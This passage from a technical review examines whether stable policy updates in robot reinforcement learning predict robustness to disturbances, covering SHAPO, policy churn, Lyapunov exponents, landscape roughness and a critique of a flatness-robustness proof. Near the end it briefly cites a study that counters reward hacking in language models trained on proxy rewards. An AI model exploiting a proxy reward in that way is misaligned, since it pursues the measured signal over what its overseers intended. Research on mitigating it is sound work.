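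As printed, both penalties also depend only on the state, so they shift the advantage of every action in a given state by the same amount. On average, this leaves an ordinary policy gradient unchanged because the action probabilities always sum to one. The standard deviation did fall on three robots, but the reason is uncertain. The penalties could have acted through PPO's clipping or the critic's training targets, or the code might differ from the formula.

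The standard deviation also counts unusually good returns as instability, and Jabs and colleagues did not report the LTP. Their results concern only claim A.

### Learning from a nearby worse policy

A robot that learns in the real world can do damage while it is still training. *SHAPO* (Mani, Pequignot and colleagues, 2026) directly counts failures during training. Unlike the LTP, its measure covers only policies that the training run uses.

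SHAPO adapts sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), a method that looks for flat solutions by taking its gradient at a nearby worse point. Its objective is the expected reward minus a weighted cost for unsafe events. Each update has four steps:

1. Compute the gradient *g* of the objective at the current parameters θ.
2. Find the small change in the parameters that should lower the objective most,

$$\epsilon = -\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{g^{\top}F^{-1}g}}\;F^{-1}g.$$

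3. Compute a new gradient, $\tilde g$, at θ + ε.
4. Go back to θ and take the real update from there, using $\tilde g$ in place of *g*.

*F* is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how strongly each parameter change alters the policy's action probabilities. The limit δ applies to ½ε<sup>⊤</sup>*F*ε, which approximates the average difference between the old and new action probabilities (their Kullback–Leibler divergence). SHAPO therefore searches among policies that act similarly, however far apart their weights are. This avoids the problem with rescaled ReLU networks described earlier. In the experiments, SHAPO also did better than a version that used ordinary distance between weights.

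Suppose, as a simplified case, that the policy draws its action from a normal distribution and δ is 0.005. The detour makes the SHAPO gradient 30% larger than the ordinary one for a bad action three standard deviations from the mean, and 24% smaller for an equally rare good action. The policy therefore learns more from rare mistakes and less from rare successes. Within about one standard deviation of the mean, the gradient is instead smaller for bad actions and larger for good ones.

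Mani and colleagues added SHAPO to several existing algorithms for learning under safety constraints. In two Safety Gym tasks, a simulated robot had to reach a goal or press buttons in the right order while avoiding hazards. In two MuJoCo tasks, a four-legged and a two-legged robot had to run without falling. The Safety Gym experiments ran for ten million steps and the MuJoCo experiments for five million, with five random seeds per setting. The researchers report that SHAPO improved safety, task performance or both in every comparison.

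SHAPO also reduced the number of episodes with very high costs. On Ant, the 95th percentile of cost per episode decreased. On Walker2d, the 80th percentile decreased but the 95th stayed near one fall per episode, so roughly 5% or more of episodes still ended in a fall. Mani and colleagues tuned δ for SHAPO but kept published settings for the original algorithms, which gives SHAPO some advantage.

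SHAPO takes little computation compared with rejecting updates. Ten million steps on one Safety Gym task took 100 minutes with SHAPO and 85 without. Most of the gain in safety came from applying it to the policy. Applying SAM only to the critic improved the return but not safety, and sometimes made safety worse.

Mani and colleagues also combined SHAPO with PPO on ordinary tasks that have no safety cost. The Ant and Walker2d agents fell less often and earned higher returns, but HalfCheetah returns improved little. They argue this is because HalfCheetah episodes never end early, so the returns have no real lower tail. However, Rahn and colleagues had seen HalfCheetah agents get stuck in positions that earned almost no reward. They used a different simulator, which may explain the disagreement.

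None of these experiments measured returns after alternative updates. SHAPO may have reduced falls by making the policy's actions more cautious, without making returns vary less across nearby policies. Mani and colleagues argue that the returns of nearby policies may predict real performance better, because a training task never fully captures the real world. This is close to claim B, but they did not test it in altered environments. Lee and Yoon did test PPO policies trained with SAM under changed physics, and a later section covers their results.

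### How single updates add up

Continued training involves thousands of updates, and even an agent that has stopped improving keeps changing what it does. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (Schaul, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) measured this in two agents that play Atari games by choosing the action with the highest estimated value. A single update changed the chosen action in about 9% of states for one agent and 6% for the other. More than 50 practitioners surveyed for the paper gave a median estimate of 1,000 updates to change 10% of the choices.

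Late in training, when scores no longer changed, each update still changed about 5% of the policy's actions. So a policy can change its actions constantly without losing return. Update stability must depend on where the changes occur and how much they reduce return, as well as on their number.

Suppressing changes in the policy can do harm. Schaul and colleagues had an agent act with an older copy of its network, refreshed only every 120,000 frames. Scores fell in some games, and when they also removed the agent's random exploratory actions, performance collapsed in most. The changing policy had been helping the agent explore. A copy refreshed about every 1,000 updates kept most of this benefit, so the policy did not need to change at every update. A training method that keeps all updates from changing behavior might therefore lower the LTP but also slow learning.

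Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, examined how such changes accumulate. An update computed from one state *s* also changes the action in another state $\bar s$, by approximately

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(\bar s) - \pi_{\text{old}}(\bar s) \approx k(\bar s, s)\,\nabla_a Q(s,a).$$

Here *Q* is the estimated value of an action, and *k* is large when the same weights influence the actions in both states. The value network undergoes the same kind of unintended changes, which alter the direction of the next policy update. The altered policy then changes the data and targets for the next value update.

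Because of this feedback, successive updates are not independent, so the earlier estimate based on a 5% risk per update could be too high or too low. A bad update may make the next one more dangerous, or the next one may repair the damage.

Tang and Berseth added a penalty on changes in the networks' outputs for states outside the current batch. This reduced unintended changes and improved learning speed or final performance on several sets of tasks, including tasks with simulated robots. The result gives claim A some support because it links steadier updates to better training. But Tang and Berseth did not relate the penalty to the spread of returns after an update.

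PPO's clipping was meant to limit how much each update changes the policy, but it acts on one sampled action at a time. In *Ordered Policy Optimization*, Cho and Xu (2026) cite earlier work in which every sampled change in probability stayed within the allowed range while the policy as a whole changed by an arbitrarily large amount. Their alternative sorts the probability ratios in each batch and sets separate limits for the most extreme ones. It performed well on MuJoCo and Atari tasks, but the extreme ratios it limits may or may not correspond to unusually low returns.

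### Collapse late in training

No published study appears to have tested whether a policy's LTP predicts a collapse thousands of updates later. A high LTP and a late collapse may be different problems. If the next update usually restores the gait, the return will dip briefly during a run through a noisy neighborhood, like the jumps that Block and colleagues saw between consecutive gradient steps. In a late collapse, the return falls and stays low.

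In *Calibrated Partial Resets*, McCutcheon, Chatzaroulas and Fallah (2026) studied lasting collapses over 400 million steps of PPO. They trained a four-legged robot in 15 runs per method and changed the ground friction every 20 million steps. They defined a collapse as a case where the return fell at least 8,000 below an earlier peak and stayed there for at least four million steps. Returns on the task ranged from about −2,000 to well over 6,000. The minimum duration excludes spikes from single updates, the events that the LTP counts.

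Ordinary PPO reached a high peak return and later collapsed to an average below zero. With a stricter threshold of 4,000, PPO and every method that periodically replaced little-used network units with new ones each collapsed in more than 40% of runs. The method McCutcheon and colleagues propose, which moves such units only part of the way back toward random starting weights, had no collapses at either threshold. A high return at one point in training therefore did not protect against a later collapse, but regular small changes to the weights helped prevent one.

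Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, offer a reason why a stable policy may not stay stable. During training, PPO adds random noise to each action, and the noise's standard deviation, σ, tends to shrink. As σ shrinks, the same small shift in the intended action has a larger effect on the probability of any particular action. Grieco and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the gradient then grows at least as fast as 1/σ and the sharpness of PPO's objective at least as fast as 1/σ². If σ falls from 1 to 0.1, the sharpness rises about a hundredfold and the largest learning rate that keeps plain gradient descent stable falls by the same factor, so a step size that is safe for one saved policy could be unsafe for a later one.

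They checked the prediction on a simulated robot arm by resetting σ every 500 iterations in 30 runs. They measured exponents slightly above 1 for the gradient and about 2 for the sharpness. The sharpness is that of PPO's training objective rather than the return landscape, so the result does not translate directly into an LTP.

Grieco and colleagues then trained a four-legged robot on ground whose friction changed every two million steps, using 100 random seeds. Under standard PPO, the reward collapsed as σ shrank. Lowering the learning rate in proportion to σ² prevented the collapse, but the reward levelled off slightly above 2,000, while other methods reached about 4,000. When they instead made σ decline as slowly as it does in runs with a penalty on large weights, PPO performed about as well as those runs. "Tolerates further training" can therefore mean either that a policy does not collapse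 or that it can still learn, and lowering the learning rate achieved only the first.

Both sets of experiments changed friction repeatedly, so they do not isolate the effect of the updates. PPO had similar trouble when the dynamics changed gradually, according to *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026). PPO can also collapse when the task does not change. In *Manifold Percolation* (2025), it did best on HalfCheetah early in training and collapsed after epoch 180, although the reward function stayed the same.

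Grieco and colleagues also tested their policies on a physical robot arm. In simulation, they took an arm that had already learned to reach for targets, locked one joint, and continued training. In some runs, they first reset σ to its starting value. On the real arm, over 50 targets, the policy from a run with a reset scored 0.045 on average, and those from runs without one scored about −0.01. Because the policies had already trained with the locked joint in simulation, this is evidence about further learning. Claim B would require the arm to work with the locked joint without any new training.

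## Sensitive dynamics as a common cause of both kinds of fragility

A robot whose motion magnifies small differences will magnify them whether they come from an update or from the environment. If the gap between the robot's old path and its new one doubles every few steps, either disturbance can make it fall. This is the best theoretical reason to expect claim B to hold. Wang, Herbert and Gao (2023) formalized this idea in *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization*.

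### How fast trajectories separate

Suppose the same policy runs twice in a deterministic simulator, from two starting states that differ by a tiny amount $\Delta_0$. After $t$ steps the two runs differ by $\Delta_t$. The *maximal Lyapunov exponent* is the long-run rate at which this gap grows:

$$\lambda = \limsup_{t\to\infty}\ \limsup_{\|\Delta_0\|\to 0}\ \frac{1}{t}\,\log\frac{\|\Delta_t\|}{\|\Delta_0\|}.$$

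After $t$ steps, the gap between the two runs is roughly $e^{\lambda t}$ times its original size. With λ = 0.1 it grows by about 10.5% per step, so a difference of 0.0001 reaches 1 after about 92 steps. The two runs look identical for most of that time, which would fit the sudden missteps of failing policies. With a negative λ, the gap closes and the robot returns to its old path.

In a chaotic system, nearby trajectories separate exponentially but all stay within a bounded region. A positive Lyapunov exponent alone does not imply chaos, since a pencil balanced on its tip also has one.

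How much a growing gap matters also depends on how strongly the algorithm discounts later rewards. Most algorithms multiply the reward at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, where the *discount factor* γ is slightly below 1. Later rewards therefore lose weight at a rate of −log γ per step, about 0.01005 for the common choice γ = 0.99. Wang and colleagues compare this rate with λ.

### One bound for starting states and parameters

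They work with costs instead of rewards. Let $V(s)$ be the total discounted cost of running a policy from state $s$, and let $J(\theta)$ be the same total from a fixed start, as a function of the parameters. Their Theorems 4.1 and 4.2 apply to deterministic policies when λ is larger than −log γ. Near the starting state $s$ and the parameters θ,

$$|V(s')-V(s)| \le C\,\|s'-s\|^{p}, \qquad |J(\theta')-J(\theta)| \le C'\,\|\theta'-\theta\|^{p}, \qquad p=\frac{-\log\gamma}{\lambda}.$$

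A function that satisfies such a bound is *Hölder continuous* with Hölder exponent $p$, and a smaller $p$ allows a rougher function. At γ = 0.99, an exponent λ of 0.02 gives $p$ ≈ 0.5, so making a nudge 100 times smaller makes the bound on its effect ten times smaller. With λ = 0.1, $p$ is about 0.1, and the same reduction shrinks the bound by only a factor of 1.6. If λ is below −log γ, the effect on $V$ is at most proportional to the nudge.

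The proof for starting states balances two limits on the difference in cost. Let δ be the initial gap.

1. While the runs are close, their costs at step $t$ differ by at most a constant times $\delta e^{\lambda t}$. Discounting multiplies this by $\gamma^t$, but the product still grows because λ exceeds −log γ.
2. The states stay within a limited region, so the difference in cost at any step has a maximum. The discounted total of everything after step $T$ is therefore at most a constant times $\gamma^T$.
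3. The gap reaches full size at about $T = \log(1/\delta)/\lambda$. At that point both parts are of order $\gamma^T$, which equals $\delta^{-\log\gamma/\lambda}$.

For parameters, Wang and colleagues follow the path that the new policy takes and compare two options at each state on it. The robot could take one action from the new policy and then return to the old one, or it could use the old policy throughout. The discounted sum of these differences is exactly $J(\theta')-J(\theta)$. Each difference comes from one slightly different action, which leads to a slightly different next state, so the first theorem limits its effect. (The proof assumes that one constant works at every state along the new path, while Theorem 4.1 covers only the starting state.)

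A change in the weights thus acts like a small nudge to the state at each step. The same algebra works for a small change in the physics, although Wang and colleagues do not derive that case. For example, a slightly heavier robot ends each step in a slightly different state, and that difference can grow. A small sensor error affects the state through the action, just as a weight update does.

However, the proof shows only that if the old policy recovers from nudges to its state, then small changes to its parameters do limited harm. Claim B needs the converse, that a policy which tolerates changes to its parameters also recovers from nudges to its state. Lee and Yoon's proposition, which the next section examines, does start from the parameters.

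### Rough in theory and rough in practice

Both theorems give upper limits on sensitivity, so a policy may be much less sensitive than they allow. For instance, if the cost is the same in every state, the landscape is smooth however chaotic the motion. Similarly, if a walking robot is rewarded for its speed, two runs may end up half a stride apart and still receive almost the same reward.

The theorems also assume an infinite horizon. Wang and colleagues note that over a finite horizon the total cost is smooth if the dynamics are differentiable. Rahn and colleagues measured undiscounted returns over 1,000 steps, so the Hölder bounds do not apply directly to their results. But a smooth function can still be extremely steep. With λ = 0.1, a gap could grow by a factor of $e^{100}$ over 1,000 steps if nothing limited it, and a slope that steep would look like a jump at any precision a computer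 can handle.

Wang and colleagues measured the roughness of real landscapes by adding random noise of scale σ to a policy's weights and computing the variance of the total cost. In a smooth landscape, that variance shrinks in proportion to σ² or faster, so a plot of its logarithm against log σ has a slope of at least 2. The slope was 1.98 for the inverted pendulum, a non-chaotic system in which the controller has to swing up a single rod. The acrobot, a chaotic two-link pendulum, had an estimated Hölder exponent of 0.43, and the hopper's slope was also far below 2. All three estimates used γ = 0.9. Plots of the cost along the gradient became rougher as γ approached 0.99, as the formula for $p$ predicts.

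These measurements used random weights, so they describe conditions at the start of training. Wang and colleagues did not report λ for the same pendulum, acrobot and hopper policies, but they plotted both quantities for the logistic map, a one-variable system whose single parameter can make it chaotic. The total cost in that system fluctuated sharply with the parameter when γ was high.

### A policy that passes every update test and fails after a nudge

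A small example from the same paper shows that update stability does not imply tolerance of disturbances. The state $s$ is a number between −1 and 1 that starts at 0. At each step, the policy multiplies $s$ by θ, and the result, clipped to that range, becomes the next state. The penalty at each step is |s|.

Since θ × 0 = 0, the state never moves and the total cost is 0 for every θ. No update can change that, so the post-update return distribution has no spread at all. But if θ is greater than 1, any error in the starting state grows until it reaches the limit. The following costs are a calculation from the example with γ = 0.99, where the highest possible total is 100:

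| θ | Cost from 0 | Cost from 0 after any update | Cost from one millionth | Cost from one trillionth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.000002 | almost 0 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 72.5 | 51.4 |

With θ = 1.5, a nudge of one millionth reaches the limit at step 35, and the policy incurs the full cost from then on. Making the nudge a million times smaller delays this only until step 69. Here λ is log 1.5, about 0.41, and $p$ is about 0.025. Wang and colleagues use the example to show that no general proof could give a better exponent than theirs.

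Measuring the update spread from a slightly different start would not expose the problem either. From a start of one millionth, the cost is high, but an update that moves θ from 1.50 to 1.51 barely changes it, raising it from 72.5 to 72.8. An engineer would notice the high cost itself, but only by testing the policy from nudged states.

The example is artificial because the start is an exact balance point where the policy's parameter has no effect. A walking robot is always moving, and a change in its weights almost always changes its path. *Fractals in rate-induced tipping* (Wang, Zheng and Altmann, 2026) studies systems outside reinforcement learning that can either settle into a stable state or escape from it, and in which the boundary between starting states with different outcomes is a fractal. If a continuous change in a parameter moves the trajectory along a continuous curve, chaotic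 dynamics stretch that curve until it crosses the boundary many times. The outcome then flips back and forth as the parameter varies, in a pattern with the same fractal scaling as the boundary. This cannot happen in the clipped example because the curve is a single point, which the dynamics cannot stretch.

They checked this on a simple one-dimensional map, the two-dimensional Hénon map and a forced pendulum. For the Hénon map, the share of cases in which a small error changes the outcome shrinks roughly as the error to the power 0.34. Halving that share requires reducing the error by a factor of about 7.5, whether the error is in the starting state or in a parameter. This is a closer connection than a shared upper bound, but it depends on the boundary between outcomes being fractal. A robot's boundary between walking and falling may or may not be fractal.

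### Exponents of trained policies

Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured Lyapunov exponents in trained policies on seven tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite. The policies were trained with SAC, TD3 or Dreamer V3, which trains its policy on trajectories predicted by a learned model of the environment. For each of the three training runs per task and algorithm, they shifted 20 starting states by 0.0001 and tracked the gap between the original and perturbed trajectories for 1,000 steps, rescaling it every ten steps to keep it small.

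On three simple tasks, moving a point mass and balancing or swinging up a pole on a cart, policies trained with SAC and TD3 had negative Lyapunov exponents, while those trained with Dreamer V3 had small positive ones. On the four tasks with a two-legged walker or a cheetah, all three algorithms produced chaotic motion. A controller that took no action had an exponent of about zero on every task, so the trained policies caused the sensitivity. In one SAC example, tilting the walker's torso by 0.0005 degrees clearly changed the rewards after about 50 steps.

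A policy could move chaotically without constantly falling. Dreamer V3 had its highest exponent, 0.169, when the walker only had to stand, yet it earned 973 out of a possible 1,000. Young and Pugeault therefore also measured how quickly the rewards of nearby runs separate. This reward exponent was also positive on all the walker and cheetah tasks. For a SAC walker, some tiny nudges reduced the total reward considerably, so a policy with a good average can still do badly from a few starting states.

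Dreamer V3 can be trained with an added penalty intended to make it less sensitive. From each state, the learned model simulates three futures under the current policy. The penalty is the variance between these futures, in both the predicted states and the model's internal memory, summed over the simulated steps. The policy thus learns to prefer actions after which the model's predictions stay close together.

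They then added random noise to every observation, with a standard deviation of up to 1. None of the policies had trained with such noise. The table compares the exponents with the results of that test:

| Task | Exponent, Dreamer V3 | Exponent with penalty | Effect of penalty on return under noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole Balance | 0.0249 | 0.0231 | higher |
| Cartpole Swingup | 0.0149 | 0.0235 | higher |
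| Walker Stand | 0.1688 | 0.0654 | about the same |
| Walker Walk | 0.1614 | 0.1405 | higher |
| Walker Run | 0.1345 | 0.1106 | higher |
| Cheetah Run | 0.0337 | 0.0283 | about the same |

The penalty improved returns under noise on four of the six tasks, which is evidence that it helps with one deployment perturbation. The results are weaker evidence that the exponent explains the improvement, because on Walker Stand the exponent fell by 61% without any gain under noise, and on Cartpole Swingup it rose by 58% but the policy still did better.

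One reason may be that the exponent describes infinitesimal perturbations, and noise with a standard deviation of 1 is much larger. A walking agent can correct every tiny error and still fall after a hard push. The penalty also acts on the short trajectories that the model predicts, so it could help against noise without changing the long-run rate at which trajectories separate.

Young and Pugeault studied sensitivity to disturbances to the state. They mention work by Rahn and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues on sensitivity to parameters, but did not measure it themselves. Their results therefore cannot show whether the policies with high exponents are also the ones that collapse after an update.

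Hosseinkhan Boucher, Semeraro and Mathelin (2025), in *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, came closer to studying both kinds of fragility. They trained policies on chaotic systems with a bonus for random actions, as SAC does, and examined how well the policies tolerated noisy observations. They report that complexity measures from statistical learning theory, applied to the trained model, can describe the connection between the bonus and tolerance of noise. This links a property of the trained model to one deployment perturbation, but that property is not the spread of returns after an update.

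### Fine-tuning for lower exponents

A follow-up, *GIFT* (Young and Pugeault, 2026), offers almost ideal material for testing the common cause. It starts with a policy that already performs well, runs it from 128 starting states, and keeps the run with the highest return as a reference. It then continues training with a new reward, which is highest when the robot moves from its current position to the next point on the reference path. The original reward typically depends on only a few quantities, such as the height and speed of the torso, whereas the new one depends on everything the robot observes.

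For SAC, the exponent was lower after fine-tuning on all six walker and humanoid tasks. On the humanoid walking task, it fell from 0.192 to 0.0034, while the return rose slightly, from 920 to 940. Before fine-tuning, all six exponents were above 0.01005, the threshold that corresponds to SAC's discount factor. Afterwards, five were below it, and the sixth, for the walker running task, was still slightly above it at 0.0106.

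According to Wang and colleagues' theory, crossing that threshold removes the exponential separation as a source of roughness. If sensitive dynamics cause both kinds of fragility, updates should make the fine-tuned policies collapse less often than the originals, and the fine-tuned policies should also cope better with disturbances. Young and Pugeault measured neither effect, although they found that runs of the fine-tuned humanoid stayed close together after a nudge of 0.0001.

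A low exponent does not necessarily mean that a policy is safe, since a robot that has fallen over and lies still is also very predictable. In the PPO results, the humanoids hardly learned the tasks, with returns between 12 and 84 out of 1,000, yet their exponents were only about 0.01. Fine-tuning lowered both the exponents and the returns further.

High sensitivity can be desirable in some places. In *A Dynamical Systems Framework for Reinforcement Learning Safety and Robustness Verification*, Nasir and Zenati (2025) map how fast trajectories starting near each state separate over a fixed number of steps. They expect a safe policy to have ridges of high values around obstacles, because robots that start on either side of a ridge steer away in different directions. The rate of separation is therefore easier to interpret for one region than as a single number for the whole policy.

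Nasir and Zenati also derive a bound for regions where the rate is low. If the rate is at most $\sigma_{\max}$ throughout a convex region, two runs that start there a distance $\delta$ apart are at most $\delta e^{\sigma_{\max}T}$ apart after $T$ steps. Over 100 steps, this limits the gap's growth to 2.7-fold for $\sigma_{\max} = 0.01$ and 22,000-fold for $\sigma_{\max} = 0.1$. The bound covers only a difference in the starting state, with the same policy and physics in both runs.

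### How random actions smooth the landscape

If the landscapes are so rough, it is surprising that gradient methods train working robots at all. Wang, Herbert and Gao (2024), in *Mollification Effects of Policy Gradient Methods*, attribute part of this success to the random noise that algorithms such as PPO add to each action during training. The algorithm improves an average over nearby actions:

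$$L(\mu,\sigma^2)=\int Q(s,a)\,\mathcal{N}(a;\mu,\sigma^2)\,da,$$

where μ is the intended action, σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and $Q(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards.

This integral is also the solution of the heat equation, with σ² as time. Action noise removes the finest ripples in $Q$ first, just as heat spreading through a metal bar removes the sharpest temperature differences first. If $Q$ has a ripple that repeats every 0.1 units of torque, noise with σ = 0.05 reduces the ripple to less than 1% of its height, but σ = 0.005 leaves 95% of it, and the roughness returns as σ shrinks toward zero.

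Too much noise causes a different problem because it also blurs the good actions. Wang and colleagues trained a hopper to stand still at four noise levels, with five random seeds each. Training succeeded at σ = 0.05 and σ = 0.5 but failed at 0.005 and 5. With the noise switched off, the landscape was fractal around the initial policy and smooth around a policy trained with σ = 0.05, which kept the hopper standing steadily. In this one case, a smooth landscape and stable motion appeared together.

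A policy can be sensitive to small parameter changes even when the dynamics are not chaotic. One example is a policy for a planar quadrotor, a simplified drone with two propellers. The drone flips over unless both propellers push equally hard, so small changes to the best policy's parameters sharply reduce its return. When Wang and colleagues started training from this policy, its return dropped after one epoch and never recovered. A high LTP may therefore have a cause other than chaos.

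This smoothing lasts only as long as the noise. Engineers usually switch the noise off after training, so a landscape that looked smooth during training may be rough for the deployed policy. Rahn and colleagues avoided this problem by testing their policies without action noise. Training with noise may still have a lasting benefit, since a policy can earn a high return under disturbed torques only if its behavior tolerates them.

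### Predicting distributions in a chaotic system

Randomness in the environment could also reduce the problem. In a chaotic system, individual trajectories are unpredictable, but the long-run share of time spent in each region is often stable. *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems* (Rudd-Jones, Musolesi and Pérez-Ortiz, 2026) applies this idea to algorithms that learn the whole distribution of returns from each state, like the critic that Jabs and colleagues used. It compares distributions using the *1-Wasserstein distance*, the average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other.

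Let $K_P$ be the largest factor by which one step can increase the distance between two nearby states, measured between the distributions of their next states. If $\gamma K_P < 1$, Rudd-Jones and colleagues prove that

$$W_1\big(Z(s_1,a),\,Z(s_2,a)\big)\le \frac{K_R}{1-\gamma K_P}\,\|s_1-s_2\|,$$

where $Z(s,a)$ is the distribution of returns after action $a$ in state $s$, and $K_R$ limits how steeply the reward changes with the state. Nearby states then have similar return distributions, even if individual runs separate exponentially.

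The condition is demanding, since at γ = 0.99 it requires $K_P$ to be below about 1.01. As Rudd-Jones and colleagues acknowledge, a deterministic and fully observed system gains nothing, because $K_P$ is then the ordinary one-step growth of the gap. The simulator in which Rahn and colleagues measured their policies is such a system. Adding the same noise to every next state doesn't help either, because it leaves the two distributions exactly as far apart as the next states would be without it. Noise helps only when it averages out the stretching, for example by blurring the state before a strongly nonlinear step.

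Rudd-Jones and colleagues compared a distributional algorithm, QRDQN, with its non-distributional counterpart, DQN, on four chaotic tasks with six random seeds each. QRDQN had little or no advantage on the two tasks where the controller could suppress the chaos by holding the system at a fixed point. It did better than DQN on the other two, where a swimmer had to reach a goal in a flow that stayed chaotic. PPO, which smooths through random actions, converged in about a fifth of the time that QRDQN or DQN needed and reached the highest returns on three of the four tasks. Every policy ran in the environment it had trained in, so these results concern how well the algorithms learn.

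## Does a flat return landscape imply tolerance of disturbances?

Lee and Yoon give a proof that starts from the parameters, as claim B requires. But it is about flatness rather than the post-update return distribution, and it covers only disturbed actions rather than deployment perturbations in general.

### The proposition and its proof

Let $R(\theta)$ be the expected discounted return of the policy with parameters θ. Lee and Yoon call a maximum θ* an *E-flat reward maximum* if it meets two conditions:

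- $R(\theta^*+\epsilon)=R(\theta^*)$ for every parameter shift ε of length up to $E$;
- some longer shift lowers the return.

Their definition of a *Δ-action robust* policy has the same form. Suppose that something adds a disturbance $\delta_t$ to the action at each step $t$. The return must stay exactly the same as long as no $\delta_t$ is longer than Δ, and some larger disturbance must lower it. Proposition 1 states that an E-flat reward maximum gives a Δ-action robust policy, where

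$$\Delta \le \|J\|\,E + O(E^2).$$

$J$ is the Jacobian of the mean action, a matrix of how much each action component changes when each weight changes. Its norm ‖J‖ is the largest factor by which $J$ can scale a parameter shift to produce an action shift. With ‖J‖ = 2 and $E$ = 0.01, the right-hand side is about 0.02.

The proof assumes that the policy draws its action from a normal distribution with mean $\mu_\theta(s)$ and a fixed covariance. It has six steps:

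1. Shift the parameters by some ε of length up to $E$. In state $s_t$, the mean action moves by $\delta_t=\mu_{\theta^*+\epsilon}(s_t)-\mu_{\theta^*}(s_t)\approx J\epsilon$.
2. The length of $\delta_t$ is therefore at most ‖J‖E + O(E²).
3. Moving the mean of a normal distribution by $\delta_t$ has the same effect as drawing from the old distribution and adding $\delta_t$. The shifted policy therefore earns what the old policy would earn under the disturbances $\delta_t$.
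4. Because of flatness, the shifted policy earns $R(\theta^*)$. The old policy therefore keeps its return under these disturbances.
5. From this, Lee and Yoon conclude that the old policy keeps its return under every disturbance of length up to ‖J‖E + O(E²).
6. Some parameter shift longer than $E$ lowers the return. They take the matching disturbance to be longer than Δ, which gives the second condition.

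The first four steps are sound, but the last two do not follow, and step 5 is the more serious problem. Step 6 assumes that a longer parameter shift always moves the action further, but some long shifts hardly change the action.

### From some disturbances to all of them

Every parameter shift produces some pattern of disturbances, but many patterns do not come from any parameter shift. For example, suppose a vehicle steers twice and loses reward in proportion to the square of its final heading error. Its policy has one parameter, θ, and turns the vehicle right by θ at the first step and left by θ at the second, plus a little random noise. The two turns cancel, so the expected return is the same for every θ. But a faulty motor that adds 0.1 to the right at each step shifts the final heading by 0.2 and lowers the expected return. Smaller faults of this kind also lower it, so the policy is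 not Δ-action robust for any positive Δ.

(As described, no shift in θ lowers the return, so the second condition of flatness fails. To meet it, let the policy add an extra turn to the right at both steps once θ exceeds 1. At θ* = 0 it is then E-flat with $E$ = 1. Step 5 would give it a tolerance of 1, and its true tolerance is zero.)

A large network can produce many more patterns. An episode of Walker2d has 1,000 steps with six torques each, or 6,000 numbers, and the network that Lee and Yoon used for it has about 9,900 weights. In principle, those weights might be enough to imitate any one sequence of disturbances. But the states at consecutive steps, 0.008 seconds apart, are nearly alike, so a small parameter shift changes the torques in both by nearly the same amount. Imitating a disturbance that pushes a hip forward at one step and backward at the next, as independent random noise on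 the torques can, would require a very large shift, probably far outside the flat region.

### An upper bound on robustness

The inequality also puts only an upper bound on the disturbance a policy tolerates, while a safety guarantee needs a lower bound. With ‖J‖ = 2 and $E$ = 0.01, a policy that tolerates disturbances of only one millionth satisfies Δ ≤ 0.02, as does one that tolerates 0.02.

The sound steps do support the converse of the proposition. If a policy keeps its return under every disturbance up to Δ, including disturbances that depend on the state, it also keeps its return under every parameter shift up to about Δ/‖J‖, because no such shift can move an action by more than Δ. Like the bounds of Wang and colleagues, this argument infers tolerance of parameter shifts from tolerance of disturbances.

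A similar problem has come up in supervised learning. In *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, Opazo (2026) examined a flatness measure that is a valid upper bound on curvature, and a robustness certificate derived from it. In one case the certificate understated the increase in loss by a factor of more than 210.

Lee and Yoon want the Jacobian to stay small, and their appendix lists weight decay, gradient clipping and bounded activation functions as ways to achieve this. But a smaller Jacobian lowers the limit in their inequality: if ‖J‖ falls from 2 to 0.1, the limit falls from 0.02 to 0.001. This makes sense because a policy's return landscape can be flat either because its actions hardly respond to its weights, which a small Jacobian suggests, or because its return hardly responds to its actions. Only the latter is robustness.

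Flatness does guarantee tolerance of one kind of disturbance, a constant offset to the actions, if the policy has output biases. Most networks add a constant, called a bias, to each output. Raising an output bias by 0.01 adds 0.01 to the corresponding torque in every state. An E-flat policy with output biases therefore keeps its return under any constant offset of length up to $E$, such as one from a badly calibrated motor. (The vehicle's policy has no bias, so the guarantee did not cover its steering fault.) In practice, the guarantee covers only small offsets. For Walker2d, where torques range from −1 to 1, Lee and Yoon searched for flatness within a radius of 0.008. The noise in their experiments had a standard deviation of up to 0.5.

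### Changed physics

Lee and Yoon describe their extension to changed dynamics and rewards as "an informal link". They reason that changed dynamics lead the robot to different states with different rewards, and that a flat maximum should tolerate such changes in reward.

Some changes in physics are equivalent to disturbed actions. A worn motor that delivers 90% of the requested torque has the same effect as a disturbance of −0.1 times the action. But Walker2d has nine velocities and only six torques, so its motors cannot produce every possible change in its motion. A slippery floor changes the forces on the feet, and the motors may be unable to reproduce that effect. Even a policy that tolerated every small action disturbance could therefore fail on a slippery floor.

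No published reply appears to have examined the proof, and later papers cite the result as established. *Flat-RLVR* (2026), which applies SAM to language models, cites it as showing robustness to "action, state, and reward uncertainties". The proposition covers only actions, so the claims about state and reward depend on Lee and Yoon's experiments, which a later section discusses.

### A version that allows small losses

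A usable definition of flatness has to allow a small drop in expected return. Lee and Yoon's networks use tanh units, which respond smoothly to their inputs. If states and rewards are bounded, the expected return of such a policy is an *analytic* function of its weights, and an analytic function that is constant on a small ball is constant everywhere. So none of their policies can be exactly E-flat unless all possible weights give the same return.

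Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) make this change in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They train language models on a *proxy reward*, such as a learned model of human preferences, and aim to keep training in regions where the proxy is accurate. In their theory, an episode consists of one state (the prompt) and one action (the whole reply). A maximum is flat if no parameter shift of length up to $E$ lowers the expected reward by more than $\hat L$, and a policy is robust with radius $D$ if no action disturbance of length up to $D$ does so.

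Their Proposition B.5 links the two with the same inequality as before, $D \le \|J\|E + O(E^2)$. It relies on Assumption B.2, which requires a normal distribution with fixed covariance and adds the new condition that the Jacobian has full row rank. Full row rank means that for every direction in action space, some change in the weights moves the action that way.

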